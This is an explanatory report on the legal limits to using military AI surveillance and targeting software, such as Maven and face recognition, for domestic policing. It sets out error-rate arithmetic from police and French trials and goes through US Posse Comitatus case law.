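# Legal Limits on Using Military AI Surveillance and Analysis Systems for Domestic Policing

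## How military AI reaches the police, and where the law can intervene

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search video, recognise people and vehicles, link records and suggest where to act. They developed many of these tools for wars abroad. A government that uses them on its own population faces legal limits that seldom matter on a battlefield: laws that keep soldiers out of police work, laws on personal data, and software companies' terms of sale.

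Countries separate soldiers from police in different ways. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use federal troops to execute civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. In the United Kingdom, soldiers may help under Military Aid to the Civil Authorities (MACA) when a civil authority asks and a defence minister approves. In France, members of the gendarmerie have military status but do ordinary police work under the interior minister. All three arrangements are older than military AI software, and it is not obvious how far any of them applies to it.

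### What the systems do

The best-documented military system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the US Department of Defense uses to analyse intelligence and choose targets. Built mainly by the data company Palantir, it grew out of Project Maven, a programme the department started in 2017 to analyse drone footage with software. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), every US combatant command (the headquarters that direct operations in a region or a field such as space) now uses the system, which has replaced between six and ten older ones.

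Four abilities of such software matter for policing. The first is video analysis, in which software finds and labels objects in footage from drones, aircraft or satellites. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven's labels appear as yellow boxes on the user's screen, and software can largely take over jobs like counting the people or vehicles in an image. Police who use this software on footage of a demonstration are monitoring the crowd.

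Face matching compares a face in an image with a stored set of faces, called a watchlist. Israel's army has used it in Gaza, where errors contributed to the wrongful arrest and interrogation of Palestinians, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

Data fusion links records about the same person or place from separate databases. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) gives an early example from Afghanistan in 2011, where Palantir's software combined scattered reports and showed that US forces had raided one location at least 20 times. The scale has grown since. According to CSIS, the command responsible for the Middle East fed Maven from 179 data sources in 2024. Toh and Ayoub list phone locations and social media analysis among the wider Maven programme's inputs.

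The last ability is ranking. Once a Maven user has picked a target, the software suggests available weapons and ranks them. Other software ranks people. Press reports describe an Israeli system called Lavender that scores each person on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Toh and Ayoub warn that such scores can rest on poor clues, such as sharing a chat group with a suspect or changing phone numbers often. A police version would produce a target list of people to stop or question.

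A single product can do several of these things, which makes it harder to permit one and forbid another. An agency that obtains a system to count a crowd may also be able to track individuals in that crowd.

### Three routes into policing

Troops can run a system on behalf of the police. In the first days of June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, the Air National Guard flew RC-26B reconnaissance planes to support law enforcement and Guard troops. It made seven flights over Minneapolis, Phoenix, Washington and El Dorado County in California (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force IG*). National Guard members are mostly part-time troops who normally serve under a state governor, though the president can call them into federal service. The Air Force's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that the National Guard Bureau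 had not obtained proper permission to use the planes in law enforcement matters (Air Force Times, 2020). Part of the problem was confusion over how to classify the RC-26B, which the bureau believed did not count as an intelligence resource.

Guard troops have since used Maven at a public event in the United States. *Washington Guard Tests Project Homeland During World Cup* (Siemandel, 2026), an official press article, reports that Washington State was among the first nine states to receive Maven and training in it for the tournament. The Guard used it to show troop positions, resources and requests for support on one display shared by commanders and civilian emergency managers. Siemandel describes no tracking of spectators, and the only civilian partners he names are emergency managers and the Seattle fire service, so the article shows only that the Guard has used the tool domestically.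 The Guard wants to keep Maven after the tournament. Two days after the article appeared, the Guard republished it without any mention of Maven.

The military can also keep control of the system and share data or results. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military deploys Maven Smart System for Hurricane Helene disaster response* (2024) reports that after the 2024 hurricane, the military gathered mapping and sensor data in Maven and worked to feed it directly to FEMA, the federal disaster agency, and to other first responders. The data included road closures and areas that aid had not yet reached. Officials told reporters that they wanted the data connections to outlast the storm. Disaster relief is very different from policing, but the arrangement would be much the same if the military sent a police force data about people.

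The police can also obtain the technology, or a civilian version of it, for themselves. Stingrays, devices that intercept signals from mobile phones, began as a military tool for tracking militants in Iraq and Afghanistan. Police departments later adopted them, and hundreds can now use Gotham, a Palantir analysis product, as Responsible Statecraft noted. Some companies supply both the military and domestic agencies. Palantir sells data fusion to US immigration enforcement, and Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons, sells the border agency surveillance towers that use AI to identify objects, according to the contracts that Toh and Ayoub collected.

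Police can also surveil crowds with equipment that did not come from the military. *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* (Koebler, 2026) reports on a webinar in which Flock, which sells cameras to police, taught officers how to watch protests, parades and fireworks shows.

The routes also overlap. When President Trump declared an emergency in Washington, D.C., in August 2025, troops and federal agents began working side by side. Nextgov's *How Trump's DC takeover could supercharge surveillance* (2025) warned that this could bring new equipment into domestic use, and that the local boards that normally oversee police technology lacked the power to stop it.

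### Why states separate soldiers from police, and why they still ask for help

The usual case for separating the military from the police starts with training. *The Dangers of Military Intervention in Civilian Law Enforcement* (Angeloni and Tremitiere, 2026), a paper for the advocacy group Protect Democracy, contrasts armed forces, which prepare to use maximum force against an enemy, with police, who learn to calm a situation and respect limits on force and searches. When the two work together, they can misunderstand each other's ordinary words. During the Los Angeles riots of 1992, a group of Marines misunderstood a police officer's order at a domestic violence call and fired more than 200 bullets, though nobody died. In 1997 a Marine corporal on a counter-drug patrol killed a Texas teenager whom he had mistaken for a threat, and the Defense Department suspended such patrols for a time.

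Very little of this applies to a sergeant who watches drone video from a distant base. The sergeant will not shoot anyone in the crowd, and the police who act on the alerts have police training. Supporters of military help can fairly say that remote analysis avoids the worst danger of putting troops on the street.

The other arguments carry over better, and some become stronger. One is about the chain of command. Soldiers are under military discipline and answer to a president or defence minister, and Angeloni and Tremitiere argue that leaders who deploy them at home tend to use them for political gain. Surveillance has also been used this way. During the Vietnam War, a US Army programme used some 1,500 agents to watch and infiltrate civil rights, anti-war and women's groups, and held files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security. Surveillance with software that fuses data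 and ranks individuals would need far fewer people.

The argument about accountability to courts also grows stronger when police use military AI. A police officer who stops someone can expect to explain the stop to a judge. Toh and Ayoub point out that courts almost never examine military operations or covert surveillance, and companies have used confidentiality agreements to stop agencies from disclosing how their products work. A person stopped because of a military alert might therefore have to get past both military and company secrecy to learn why.

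Governments ask the military for help with policing because the armed forces own aircraft, sensors and analysts that a city police force lacks, and their software handles quantities of data that people cannot. CSIS cites an estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from one company's satellites. In army exercises, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. These capabilities would appeal to a police commander facing a very large crowd.

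The case for deploying the military at home is strongest in emergencies. More than 50,000 National Guard members deployed after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and Angeloni and Tremitiere, who oppose military policing, accept that such deployments have proved necessary when events overwhelm civilian authorities. They find the case for routine deployments much weaker. The deployment that began in Washington, D.C., in August 2025 cost an estimated $223 million in its first three months, and Guard officials could not point to any concrete reduction in crime from it.

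As police forces acquire their own aircraft and software, they also have less need to borrow soldiers, so rules about soldiers matter less. By February 2026, more than 1,000 US public safety agencies held the federal waivers they need to run automated drone programmes, according to a post on Techdirt's *surveillance drones* page.

### Six things a rule can regulate

A legislature, court or company that wants to limit these systems has six main choices for what its rule should apply to.

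| What the rule regulates | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Who may run the system or act on its results | The Posse Comitatus Act |
| The request | Who must ask for military help, and who must approve it | MACA; in France, the requisition, a formal written demand by a civil authority |
| The institution | Which force does the work, and which minister directs it | The French gendarmerie |
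| The data | What the state may collect, buy, link and keep | Limits on buying phone location records from brokers |
| The use | What anyone, soldier or police officer, may do with the system | European limits on live face recognition |
| The sale | What the supplier allows the customer to do | Contract terms against mass domestic surveillance |

Which routes a law covers depends on whether it regulates who operates the system or how police request military help. A rule about operators is strongest when soldiers run the system themselves. It is weaker when they only pass results to the police, because its application then depends on whether sending an alert counts as police work. Neither rule covers a police force that has bought the same software, because the force can use it without soldiers or a request.

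The request can still be a point of control, because someone has to put in writing what they want the military to do. In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking that troops detain or arrest lawbreakers. The Intercept's *Kristi Noem Told Us She Asked for Soldiers to Arrest Protesters* (2025) describes how her department first confirmed a request for arrests, then told reporters to disregard the statement and said that the troops' posture had not changed. The Daily Beast reported that Noem also asked for "drone surveillance support" in the letter. Drone surveillance is harder to classify than arrests, which are plainly police work.

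Rules on data and use apply to the information or the activity regardless of who is involved, so in principle they cover all three routes. But they depend on an outsider finding out what the system did, which is hard when an army operates it. Rules on sale apply before the customer has the product, but they bind only the parties to the contract. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to drop terms that barred the use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance, and the Department of Defense responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Kraus observes that other companies were more willing to accept the department's terms.

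### A protest under a military drone

A single hypothetical case can test all of these rules. Soldiers fly a drone over a protest of about 50,000 people in a city centre. Software counts the crowd, tracks individuals, and compares faces with a watchlist of 500 people. When it finds a likely match, it alerts the police, who decide whom to stop. The footage remains on a server after the protest ends.

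Counting people, following someone, matching a face, sending an alert and storing the data are legally separate acts. Counting reveals almost nothing about any one person, while following someone reveals where they went and whom they stood beside. Face matching adds a name. The alert links a soldier's work to a police officer's stop, and stored data can be searched again a year later with a different watchlist.

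The closest real precedent stops short of most of this. According to PBS, the Guard planes of 2020 gathered information about crowd size, crowd movement and fires, and did not monitor individuals. But Air Force Times reported that their sensors were too coarse to tell people's features apart, which partly explains the finding that the flights collected no personal information. A drone with sharper sensors would not have that limit. Surveillance can also have an effect even if it is inaccurate or leads to no stops. After the US border agency, a civilian body, flew Predator drones over Los Angeles in June 2025, a letter to Noem published by Senator Markey's office (2025) argued that even perfect face recognition could discourage people from assembling and speaking.

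Small changes to the example would change which route it follows. If the air force films the protest for its own purposes and later gives the police a recording, soldiers have passed on data. If the police fly their own drone with the same software, the people in the square would notice no difference, but none of the law on military help applies because no soldier is involved.

The example raises the same four questions under each country's law. Who may run the drone and its software? Who must authorise the flight, and can that person refuse? What may the soldiers or the police keep, and does that include the faces of people the software did not match? If somebody breaks the rules, does a soldier face prosecution, does a judge exclude the evidence, or does nothing happen?

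## What crowd monitoring and target lists compute, and how often they are wrong

In the protest example, several calculations take place between the drone filming the crowd and an officer stopping someone, and each can go wrong differently. Unlike a miscount of the crowd, a wrong face match can send police after a particular innocent person.

### From video to alert

Crowd-monitoring software finds people with a neural network trained on images in which workers have marked them. The network draws a box around each figure or head in a frame, and in a thin crowd the software can count the boxes. In a packed square, bodies hide one another, so developers often use density estimation, in which the network assigns each small patch of the image a fraction of a person and the fractions add up to the count. The operator can then get an estimate of 50,000 people without any record of where a particular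 person stood.

To follow someone from frame to frame, a tracker predicts where each box will move next and joins it to the new box that best fits the predicted position and the person's appearance. When two people cross, or someone walks under a tree, the tracker can lose the person or switch to somebody else. Cameras don't record a person's movement in the gaps between them, so the software matches people across cameras by clothing and build, which researchers call re-identification. An operator can use it to learn that the person at the fountain is probably the one who was at the station an hour ago, but not to learn the person's name.

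Face matching compares faces in a crowd with photographs on a watchlist. A neural network converts each face into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and is trained to produce similar lists for two photographs of the same person. The system stores an embedding for every watchlist photograph and calculates a similarity score between each of them and the face in the crowd. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors *a* and *b*, which equals *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|). If the highest score reaches the operator's threshold, the system sends an alert with the matching photograph.

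Two rates measure the system's accuracy. The hit rate is the share of listed people passing the camera whom the system correctly flags. The false alert rate is the share of unlisted people passing the camera whom it flags by mistake.

### Why a small error rate can mean mostly wrong alerts

Suppose that 20 of the 500 people on the watchlist attend the protest of 50,000, that the system catches 90% of them, and that it wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The results are:

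- true alerts: 20 × 0.9 = 18
- false alerts: 49,980 × 0.001 ≈ 50

Of the 68 alerts, 18 are correct, or roughly one in four. If the false alert rate falls to 0.01%, the system gives 18 true alerts and about five false ones, so nearly four in five are correct.

The first result is poor because unlisted people outnumber listed ones by about 2,500 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces many errors. The result also depends on how many listed people attend, which the police cannot know beforehand. If only two do, even the better system is right about only one in four of the people it flags.

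The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, advises keeping the false alert rate below 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, in most operations, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). A force that only just meets this guidance could still be wrong in three out of four alerts.

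The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested a commercial facial recognition system with 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. In the summer of 2022, the volunteers each walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times, mixed in with the public. The laboratory later ran the video against some 180,000 police custody photographs, once with the volunteers' own photographs added, to count hits, and once without them, to count false alerts. It found that the false alert rate is proportional to the size of the watchlist, because each photograph adds another chance of a lookalike, while the hit rate hardly changes with watchlist size.

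Applied to the protest, with 20 listed people present, the laboratory's rates give these averages:

| Threshold | True alerts | False alerts, 500 photographs on the watchlist | False alerts, 180,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 18.8 | 1.7 | 600 |
| 50 | 18.3 | 0.7 | 260 |
| 55 | 17.9 | 0.2 | 85 |
| 60 | 17.3 | under 0.1 | 25 |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 loses fewer than two of the true alerts and removes about 96% of the false ones. The size of the watchlist matters even more. With 500 photographs and good cameras at street level, false alerts are rare at any of these settings, and the 0.1% in the example looks too high. If the operator loads a whole custody database, the same software at the same threshold can flag hundreds of innocent people.

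The test conditions were easier than they would be with a real watchlist. The laboratory used photographs of the volunteers taken on the same day as the video, whereas a wanted person's photograph may be years old. The days were bright, and organisers asked volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras. Even so, the hit rate at threshold 55 varied from 84% on one day to 93% on another.

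At threshold 55, all seven false alerts came from three volunteers, one Asian and two Black. Someone who resembles a listed person may therefore repeatedly set off alerts at protests. At threshold 45, the false alert rate was 3.5% for Black volunteers and 0.1% for white ones. The laboratory considers the software fair at 55 and above because the differences there are too small to distinguish from chance. But with only three people affected, the test had little chance of detecting a real difference.

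### What police have measured on the street

Police forces report false alert rates far below the 0.1% limit. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports that more than three million faces passed its cameras in London in a single year and produced 12 false alerts. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says a five-month trial in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces and gave nine false alerts. The police there put the error rate at 0.00065%, but Civil Liberties Australia disputes how they calculated it.

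The error rate depends heavily on the denominator. False alerts divided by all faces scanned give the chance that a passer-by is flagged by mistake, while false alerts divided by all alerts give the chance that a flagged person is the wrong one. By the second measure, the Metropolitan Police's error rate fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The 2020 figure is what the protest calculation would predict for a system with a modest error rate and few listed people in the crowd.

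A very accurate system can still be of little use if the people it looks for are absent. The British Transport Police spent £320,000 on a rail trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

Police counts leave out listed people whom the cameras missed, since nobody knows who they were, and outsiders cannot always check the counts. The Metropolitan Police put up fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, monitored them remotely and kept officers on the street to make the stops, much as soldiers and police would divide the work in the protest example. The force counted one false alert among almost half a million people but did not release the full evaluation, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*.

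Race is also a concern in live facial recognition. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Essex Police paused its live system after finding possible accuracy and bias problems, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator.

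Supporters of the technology reply that people are worse at the same task. In two standard tests that ask whether two photographs show the same person, error rates reached 32.5% and 34%, according to Policing Insight. This is a fair point for the software, but it also weakens the usual safeguard of having an officer check each alert. Suppose the officer who checks the 68 alerts in the first calculation wrongly rejects a third of the true ones and wrongly accepts a third of the false ones. About 12 true alerts and 17 false ones would remain, so most of the stops would still be mistaken, and six listed people would be missed. The officer may do worse than that, since the software selects strangers who look like people on the list.

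If the police later compare a still from the protest with a national database, they are using retrospective face recognition, and good results from a live system are weak evidence that such searches are accurate. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that the National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm that searches Britain's Police National Database and found false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, in what the laboratory called a limited set of circumstances. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner complained that the regulator had only just heard of the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

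The Home Office then asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and it reported in November 2026. Some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead and needs further checks before an arrest, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026). Officers had also uploaded blurred images and images with several faces in them, and police had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted.

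### Counting crowds: the French evaluation

France has tested software that monitors crowds without identifying anyone. A 2023 law allowed a trial around the 2024 Olympics, in which the software sent an alert when it detected any of a fixed set of events, such as a dense crowd, a person in a closed area or an abandoned bag. An official committee chaired by Vigouroux assessed the results in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025).

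The software did reasonably well on crowd density. The Paris police recorded 401 density alerts during the Paralympics, of which 42 were false. The Paris transport operator RATP had 305 correct density alerts and 41 false ones during the Olympics. About one alert in ten was wrong. Operators had often set high alert thresholds, such as more than ten people at a density above five per square metre, which reduced false alerts but may also have hidden real problems. Cameras mounted too high could not reliably distinguish tightly packed people, and cameras placed too close did not capture whole bodies.

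The software's detection of sudden crowd movement, which matters most to a commander who fears a crush, was almost impossible to assess. RATP set the speed threshold so high that it received no such alerts at the Games, and the national railway, SNCF, received only two in its whole trial. The software could also confuse a sudden movement with a group walking calmly in the same direction.

Abandoned-object detection had the worst results of the widely tested uses. Of SNCF's 270 alerts at the Olympics, 168 were false, and 81 of the 102 correct ones were for cleaning equipment. The software sometimes flagged people who sat still, including homeless people, as abandoned objects. Cannes tried gun detection at its film festival and got false alerts for outstretched arms and someone scratching their nose. The town's system raised 37,194 alarms of all kinds during the festival, and none required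 an officer to check in person. Cannes's results improved later in the year, after the town chose cameras mounted lower and adjusted the settings.

Correct alerts seldom led to action either. RATP had 1,569 correct alerts during the Olympics and passed 14 of them to its security command post. The committee attributes this partly to the huge number of police already on site, so the trial probably understates what the software could do at an ordinary event. The lack of data on missed events is a more serious gap, because finding them requires someone to watch all the video and compare it with the alerts, which the operators rarely did. After crowding at the Gare de Lyon in July 2024, SNCF checked why it had received no density alert and found that none of the cameras set up to detect crowding could have seen it. The Sénat, France's upper house, concluded in 2025 that the results were too limited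 to justify either keeping or dropping the system.

### Matching people from the air

The British and French cameras mostly stood a few metres above the ground, where they had a better view of people than a drone does. From directly overhead, a drone captures hair and shoulders. To capture a face, it has to film at an angle from farther away, which leaves fewer pixels for each person. *Rectifying Geometry-Induced Similarity Distortions for Real-World Aerial-Ground Person Re-Identification* (2026) explains that steep angles and changes of scale break the assumptions behind matching methods designed for ground cameras.

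Raising a drone by a metre or two can make face recognition much less accurate. In *Non-frontal face recognition using GANs and memristor-based classifiers* (2026), software correctly identified faces in a small set of drone photographs about 70% of the time from 3 metres up, 51% from 4 metres and 40% from 5 metres. Generating an artificial front view of each face before matching it raised these figures, but some of the detail in the generated face comes from the network rather than the camera.

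Re-identification, which uses the whole body, works at greater distances but also becomes less accurate as distance grows. *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026) tested matching between drones and ground cameras. The correct person came first in 36% of searches when the drone flew at 10 metres, and in 16% at 15 metres. *VReID-XFD* (2026) reports the results of a competition on recognising people in video from far away, including from heights at which a police or military drone is more likely to fly. It uses average precision, which measures how near the top of the results the right person appears, with 100% as a perfect score. When entrants matched people between aerial videos, average precision was 23% at low altitude and under 7% at the highest. For matching aerial video to ground cameras, it fell less steeply, from 33% to 18%, and the sharp drop came above 80 metres.

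The protest calculation needs a hit rate at a fixed threshold. These scores do not provide one, but they suggest that 90% is optimistic for a drone. If the drone identified only 40% of the 20 listed people and the false alert rate stayed at 0.1%, the police would get eight true alerts and 50 false ones, so about one alert in seven would be right. Lowering the threshold to identify more of the listed people would also add false alerts.

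The technology is improving, and better system design can reduce some of its weaknesses. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of the past decade's research, describes BRIAR, a US intelligence research programme on recognising people from 300 metres or more, including from drones. In *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration*, the drone locates people and ground cameras supply the finer detail. In a protest operation built that way, a military drone would pick out a person and a police camera would confirm the face, making it harder to say where the military's role ends.

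### From records to a target list

To build a target list, linkage software first decides which records belong to the same person by comparing fields such as name, birth date and address. A common method gives each matching field a weight, log(*m*/*u*), where *m* is the chance that the field matches when both records belong to one person and *u* is the chance that it matches for two strangers. If birth years agree 95% of the time for the same person and one time in 70 for strangers, a match multiplies the odds that the records belong together by about 66. A database of a million people would still hold some 14,000 with the same birth year, so several fields must match. The software links the records when the total weight of the matching fields passes a cut-off. A wrong link puts a stranger's history into someone's profile, and the error affects everything later calculated from that profile.

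The software then turns each profile into features, numbers such as how many flagged people someone has phoned or how often they have changed address. A model combines these features, including the weak clues that Toh and Ayoub criticise in military scoring, into a score. The software ranks everyone by score and cuts the list off at a certain score or at the number of names that staff can handle.

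A target list of fixed length can name more people than there are real suspects, and better software cannot solve this. If the police ask for the 500 people most likely to be violent at a protest, and only 100 people in the city intend any violence, even a perfect ranking would include 400 who do not, though all 500 would look like suspects.

Errors in scores are also harder to discover than errors in face matching. An officer who stops the wrong person after a face match can see the mistake by checking an identity card. When a person is listed because of a score, the officer can use the card to confirm that they are the person on the list, but not that they belong there. The British laboratory's tests do not cover this kind of error, and few error rates for military target lists have been published.

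### How police and military uses differ

British police forces work to a stated error limit of 1 in 1,000, and a laboratory measures whether systems meet it. The figures that CSIS cites for Maven show how much labour the system saves but not how often it misidentifies people. Outsiders therefore have much less evidence about errors in military systems, but this does not show that armies accept more mistakes than police do. The wrongful arrests in Gaza show that the mistakes can be serious. If soldiers run the system at a protest, they may also set the threshold, and so decide how many innocent people the police stop.

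A system's accuracy also depends on the people and places it has learned from. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* reports that one re-identification method scored 84.9% and 73.5% on two sets of images from ground cameras, but 42.1% on images from the air. The French committee also found that results in real stations and streets differed from those in the laboratory, and that rain, darkness and unfamiliar furniture caused errors. Maven's accuracy on footage from wars abroad, whatever it was, would be a poor guide to accuracy on a crowd in a European or American city, and so would a British test on volunteers walking towards a camera.

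Police and military uses differ most in the chance to contest a result. A person whom police wrongly stop can argue with the officer, though this does not always help. South West Londoner describes a man whom officers held for 30 minutes after a false match, even though he showed them identity documents. People who are wrongly stopped can also complain or go to court afterwards, and regulators and inspectors can examine police records, as they did in Britain. Courts seldom examine military operations, so someone on a military target list has fewer ways to contest the result.

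Each false alert attaches a listed person's name to a stranger's face, so, as the National Physical Laboratory notes, it can record the listed person as present somewhere they never went. In the first version of the protest calculation, up to 50 listed people could acquire such a record. Nobody would stop them, so they would have no reason to ask what the file contains, and some would never know there was anything to contest.

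## United States: soldiers run the system and police make the arrests

In the protest example, a soldier runs the drone and its software, and a police officer makes every stop. If the soldier serves in the US armed forces under federal command, the Posse Comitatus Act applies, and the arrangement is legal only if the soldier is helping the police rather than enforcing the law. Since 1991 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice federal agencies follow, has treated remote surveillance as helping the police. But in 2014 and again in 2015, a federal appeals court held that a Navy investigator had broken the rules when he used software to look for suspects among civilians.

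### The Act and its three tests

The Act is a single sentence under which anyone who willfully uses the armed forces "as a posse comitatus or otherwise to execute the laws" faces a fine or up to two years in prison, unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly authorises the use. A posse comitatus was the group of residents a sheriff could summon to help keep order. Until recently the Act named only the Army and the Air Force. The current text also names the Navy, the Marine Corps and the Space Force, according to the Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained*. No version has defined "execute the laws".

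Congress passed the Act in 1878, after southern states objected to the Army policing their elections during Reconstruction, the years after the Civil War. According to the Brennan Center, white supremacists had by then regained power in those states and in Congress, and wanted to stop federal troops from interfering as they built a system of racial segregation. The Center still defends the Act on the older principle that soldiers should stay out of civilian government, which it traces to the British army's abuses in the American colonies.

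The Act then fell into disuse. In 1948 a federal court called it "obscure and all-but-forgotten", and as late as 1991 it had apparently never led to a prosecution, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Military Use of Infrared Radars Technology to Assist Civilian Law Enforcement Agencies* (1991). Judges had to interpret it after protesters occupied the village of Wounded Knee, South Dakota, in 1973 and the military helped civilian agents respond. Two judges held that even an officer's tactical advice would be unlawful if civilian agents acted on it. Others allowed the military to help from the background, and their approach prevailed. Courts now use three tests to decide whether military help violates the Act.

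Under the compulsion test, the military violates the Act if it regulates, forbids or compels something that civilians do. In *Bissonette v. Haig* (1985), people who had been at Wounded Knee sued over surveillance from military aircraft, and over roadblocks and armed patrols that, they said, had held them prisoner. The appeals court held that the roadblocks would violate the Act if the claims were true, because soldiers would have restrained people's movement, but that the aerial surveillance did not violate it. A drone over a protest restrains nobody, so the government should pass this test easily.

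The direct participation test asks whether soldiers take an active part in law enforcement or only support it. In *United States v. Red Feather* (1975), another Wounded Knee case, the judge listed tasks of each kind:

| Active, and so forbidden | Passive, and so allowed |
|---|---|
| Arresting someone | Being present to report whether troops are needed |
| Seizing evidence | Planning for a possible deployment |
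| Searching a person or a building | Advising police on tactics or logistics |
| Investigating a crime | Delivering and maintaining equipment |
| Interviewing witnesses | Training police to use that equipment |
| Pursuing an escaped civilian prisoner | Flying aerial photographic reconnaissance |
| Searching an area for a suspect | |

The drone in the protest example belongs in both columns. Photographing a crowd from the air is aerial reconnaissance, and using software to compare every face in the square with a watchlist is searching an area for suspects. The judge could treat these as separate tasks in 1975 because someone on the ground had to go through the photographs afterwards.

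Military help fails the pervasion test if it runs through the civilian operation so thoroughly that the military has in effect taken the lead. This can happen even if soldiers never meet a member of the public. In *Hayes v. Hawes* (1990), a Navy investigator shared information with police and gave other help in a drug case near a naval base. The court found no violation because he took no part in the arrest, the search or the handling of evidence. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, military help is unlawful if it fails any one of the three tests.

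### The statutes that permit support

In 1981 Congress passed laws to make it easier for the military to help the police, mainly against drugs. Congressman Harold Sawyer complained that many lower-level commanders were reluctant to give the police more help for fear of prosecution under the Act, according to Mirasola's *The War on Drugs and Trump's Domestic Uses of the Military*. The Department of Defense did not want the work, and Caspar Weinberger, then defense secretary, called the idea "pretty absurd" in 1985. Congress created a separate fund for it anyway, and now regularly provides more than $1 billion a year for the department's counter-drug missions.

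The laws are now sections 271 to 275 of Title 10 of the US Code. Older opinions and judgments cite them as sections 371 to 375. Section 271 allows the military to give police any information about crimes that it collects in the normal course of training or operations. Sections 272 and 273 allow it to lend equipment and facilities, and to provide training and advice. Section 274 allows military personnel to maintain and operate equipment for law enforcement agencies. Section 275 requires the defense secretary to issue rules that prevent troops from participating directly in "a search, seizure, arrest, or other similar activity". For drug cases, section 284 adds a longer list of permitted support, including the detection and monitoring of air, sea and surface traffic.

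In 1988, Congress changed section 274 in two ways that matter for surveillance. One change allowed troops to operate equipment for aerial reconnaissance, where the law had previously covered little more than tracking ships and aircraft. The other, now section 274(c), lets troops operate equipment for purposes the section does not list, as long as they do not directly participate in a law enforcement operation. The legislators who negotiated the final text wrote in their report that the reconnaissance flights were for "reconnaissance of property and not for surveillance of persons". That sentence is not in the statute, so a court could give it weight but would not have to follow it.

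Department of Defense Instruction 3025.21, issued in 2013, carries out section 275. This internal rule bars the department's personnel, including its civilian employees, from making arrests, conducting searches, collecting evidence or acting as investigators for the police. It also bars them from "surveillance or pursuit of individuals, vehicles, items, transactions, or physical locations." The government's lawyers read the surveillance ban much more narrowly than an ordinary reader, who would conclude that soldiers may not follow a protester with a drone.

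### How surveillance came to count as support

In a 1978 letter setting out its general approach, the Office of Legal Counsel wrote that military help was lawful if soldiers had no contact with the people the police were pursuing, there was no actual or potential use of military force, and the military did not control the civilian officials. The further soldiers are from the people they watch, the less likely they are to meet or threaten anyone, so distance makes their help more likely to be lawful.

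In about 1990, drug agents asked the Army to fly helicopters with infrared cameras over private land, including a barn where they suspected someone was growing marijuana. The cameras detect heat from a building's surface, and an unusually hot roof can be a sign of grow lamps. Defense Department lawyers thought such flights were searches under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, and that section 275 therefore prohibited them.

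The Office of Legal Counsel disagreed in its 1991 opinion. Section 275 lists "search" beside "seizure" and "arrest", which both normally involve physical contact. The Office concluded that Congress had meant to ban, at most, searches in which soldiers touch people or their property, and perhaps only those likely to bring soldiers face to face with civilians. It also pointed out that the department's reading would ban the same aerial reconnaissance that Congress had just authorised. The Office's *Fourth Amendment Implications of Military Use of Forward Looking Infrared Radars Technology* (1992) then advised that the flights were not Fourth Amendment searches at all. The Supreme Court undercut that position for private homes in 2001.

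The argument from authorised reconnaissance is good for a flight over a barn but weaker for one over a crowd, because the Office answered the legislators' remark about "surveillance of persons" by noting that these flights would look at property. The Office's emphasis on confrontation also fits awkwardly with *Red Feather*, where the judge ruled out military searches of buildings whether or not anybody was inside. The Office replied that soldiers who search buildings are likely to end up confronting someone.

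Three years later the Office extended its reasoning to the surveillance of people. The FBI and other agencies lacked staff who understood the languages spoken on some of their wiretaps, including those on Asian drug organisations, and asked to borrow soldiers who did. Dellinger, then head of the Office, approved the request in *Use of Military Personnel for Monitoring Electronic Surveillance* (1994). He applied all three tests and concluded that a soldier who listens to a call compels nobody, takes no active part in enforcing the law and does not pervade the work of civilian agents. He did not approve having soldiers place microphones inside buildings, because they might meet the people who lived or worked there.

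Under the wiretap plan, a court had to authorise the listening beforehand and a civilian law enforcement officer had to supervise the listeners, safeguards that the protest flight might lack. The wiretap law allows "government personnel" to monitor calls, but Dellinger declined to treat this alone as permission to use soldiers, because Congress had apparently not considered them when it chose those words.

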